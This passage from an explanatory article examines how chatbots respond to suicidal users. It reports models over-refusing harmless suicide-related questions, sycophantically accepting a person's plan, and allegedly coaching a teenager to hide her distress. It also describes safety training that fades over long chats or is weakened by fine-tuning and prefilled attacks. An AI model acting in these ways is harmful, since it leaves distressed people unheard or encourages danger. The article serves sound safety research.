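However, when Goel and colleagues suppressed the tendency to refuse in two of the models, the replies did not become safer. A model that no longer refuses still has to learn what to say to distressed users.

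Correction can also make a model too cautious. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash without its detector on suicide-related questions that clinicians had rated by risk. Ash directly answered about 5% of the questions rated very low risk, while three versions of GPT-5 answered all of them directly. Indirect answers counted as appropriate for dangerous questions in the test, but they would frustrate someone asking something harmless.

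Anthropic reports that its 4.5 models refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests about topics such as suicide prevention research. This is reassuring, but it doesn't measure how the models respond to someone who says how they feel without asking for anything.

### A small look inside the replies

Goel and colleagues also explored why models give inattentive replies. They used software to estimate which internal features of a model contributed to particular words, then grouped related features into concepts. They produced a graph for each of three small models, based on only 20 inattentive replies in total.

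In six replies from Gemma-2-2B, concepts for distress appeared alongside hedging such as "I'm not a professional". In seven replies from Llama-3.2-1B, cues about suicide led to concepts for depression, and then to forum formatting, first-person disclosure and apology. In seven replies from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model seemed to follow a supportive letter template, which had little connection to the concepts for suicide risk.

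The Llama graph comes closest to showing forum norms shaping a reply to a suicidal person, but it is weak evidence. Goel and colleagues chose replies that scored badly for inattention, a language model named the concepts, and the graphs describe associations rather than causes. They had to analyze Qwen's replies using a different model. The article also doesn't specify whether the Llama model had been post-trained, and forum style would be unsurprising in a base model.

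### Why long conversations are harder

A correction that works on the first message may weaken by the fiftieth. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues measured one form of this in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (2026). They inserted 400 statements, with or without suicidal thoughts, at different points in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Then 49 models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. The score combined precision and recall:

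F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Every family of models did worse as conversations grew longer, while clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. But eight of the nine proprietary models started high enough that they still scored above the clinicians' average at 200 turns.

The drop depended on the conversation's content as well as its length, and was largest in adversarial conversations. When the researchers repeated the instructions, 12 leading models regained a median of 89% of their lost performance in the therapy transcripts, but only 38% in the adversarial ones. So in therapy-like conversations, the models had mostly kept the ability to recognize suicidal thoughts, but the instructions had lost their influence. Developers could respond by repeating crisis guidance every few turns. The study tested recognition rather than replies, so it doesn't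 show whether reminders would also keep a model asking questions.

The genre weights described earlier offer one explanation of how replies could deteriorate. Suppose post-training has cut the weight of a pro-self-harm community to 1%, as in the worked example, and each despairing message doubles the odds that the text belongs to that community:

odds after n messages = (0.01 / 0.99) × 2ⁿ.

After seven messages the weight would be 56%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the model's own replies. Each good reply is evidence that the text is a conversation with a careful helper, which lowers the weight. If the model starts to agree with the person's despair, its replies raise the weight, as the user's messages do.

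The automated audit SIM-VAIL tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Risk built up over several turns, although newer models did better. OLMo-2-32b's behavior also changed gradually, but its fading invitations to continue show it withdrawing from the user rather than agreeing too much.

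OpenAI claimed in October 2025 that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. The chart published with the claim covers requests for self-harm instructions, so it mainly measures whether a model keeps refusing, not whether it keeps responding attentively to the user. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* announced new tests that simulate extended mental health conversations.

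In May 2026, OpenAI reported a 50% improvement in how often its model gave the intended response in long conversations where the risk becomes clear only gradually. It didn't give the starting rate, but that rate can't have been higher than about 67%, because a 50% increase would then exceed 100%. Before the update, the model therefore missed the intended response in at least a third of these conversations. OpenAI had chosen them to be difficult, so the model probably did better in ordinary ones.

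The same update added safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations improved by 39%. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for accuracy. An error in a note could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later chat, though OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time.

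### Referral by formula, and what the law requires

Correction has made referral dependable, but not always helpful. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that assesses products used by children, found that Claude kept offering crisis resources when testers pushed back or changed the subject. This persistence protects someone who is minimizing a real danger, but a person who has just explained why they won't call a helpline could feel unheard. Common Sense Media concluded that a general-purpose assistant can't reliably balance informing, listening and referring, and advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

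In the clinicians' protocol from *Risk and Refusal*, every crisis-level reply follows the same six steps in the same order. This is better than a bare helpline notice because one of the steps responds to the person's feelings. But thousands of people would still get nearly the same message, including people who avoid helplines.

Laws on crisis protocols also focus on referral. In *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, Moen (2026) counts two state laws that require such a protocol. California's law, as enacted in 2025, bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. New York's law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, along with a similar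 referral. A company could meet the referral requirement with a detector and a banner, without improving the model's reply.

It isn't settled which chatbots these laws cover. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a lawsuit against Google that invokes California's law on behalf of a 13-year-old who used Gemini through Google's search page. The suit alleges that the chatbot coached her to hide her distress from her family and that nobody at home or school received an alert. A court may have to decide whether a search assistant counts as a companion chatbot.

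Anthropic has published its own protocol, which also covers warnings that reach the company from users or other people rather than from its detector.

### Is the correction shallow?

A correction is shallow if it changes a model's usual reply but leaves the old way of replying intact and easy to bring back. We have reason to expect shallow corrections from preference training, because its formula only makes unwanted replies rarer.

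Several experiments described earlier support the idea that post-training doesn't simply overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. A small model often continued a harmful answer once attackers had supplied its opening, and fine-tuning on math problems weakened other models' safety training. Some effects of pretraining text about AI also persisted through later training.

When a model expresses concern but still gives harmful help, two lessons from post-training may be in conflict, since that stage rewards models for doing what users ask as well as teaching them to show concern. These replies also look like shallow correction, as if the model had learned to add a sympathetic paragraph and otherwise complete the task as before, but the tendency to complete the task needn't come from pretraining.

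The best evidence that correction affects more than the opening of a conversation comes from a test by Anthropic. Newer Claude models were given real conversations in which older models had sometimes replied badly, and continued them as if the earlier replies were their own. If correction affected only the opening, the newer models should have kept replying badly. Instead, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5, released in the same generation as Opus 4.5, did so 73% of the time, so a newer model won't necessarily recover as well.

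Models did much worse on a similar test of sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of conversations and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off in training, which made Opus warmer and encouraged Haiku to push back, sometimes more than users liked. These figures aren't comparable with the 91%, because the conversations weren't chosen for containing bad replies. They still matter for crisis conversations, where the most dangerous replies are warm ones that accept a person's plan. Training for warmth and training for disagreement could each leave a different part of the problem unsolved.

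None of these tests shows what a weakened model falls back on. In the failures that testers report, the model mostly behaves like an overeager or overcautious assistant, and hardly ever like a forum member. That counts somewhat against the idea that forum norms return easily once the correction weakens, though testers weren't looking for them. A direct test would be to fine-tune a finished model on harmless text, such as math problems, and compare its replies to disclosures before and after. If the replies became shorter and more personal, or began to accept a person's plan, that would suggest that forum norms had returned. If they only became less consistent about giving a helpline number, the fine-tuning would have weakened the correction without bringing back forum norms.
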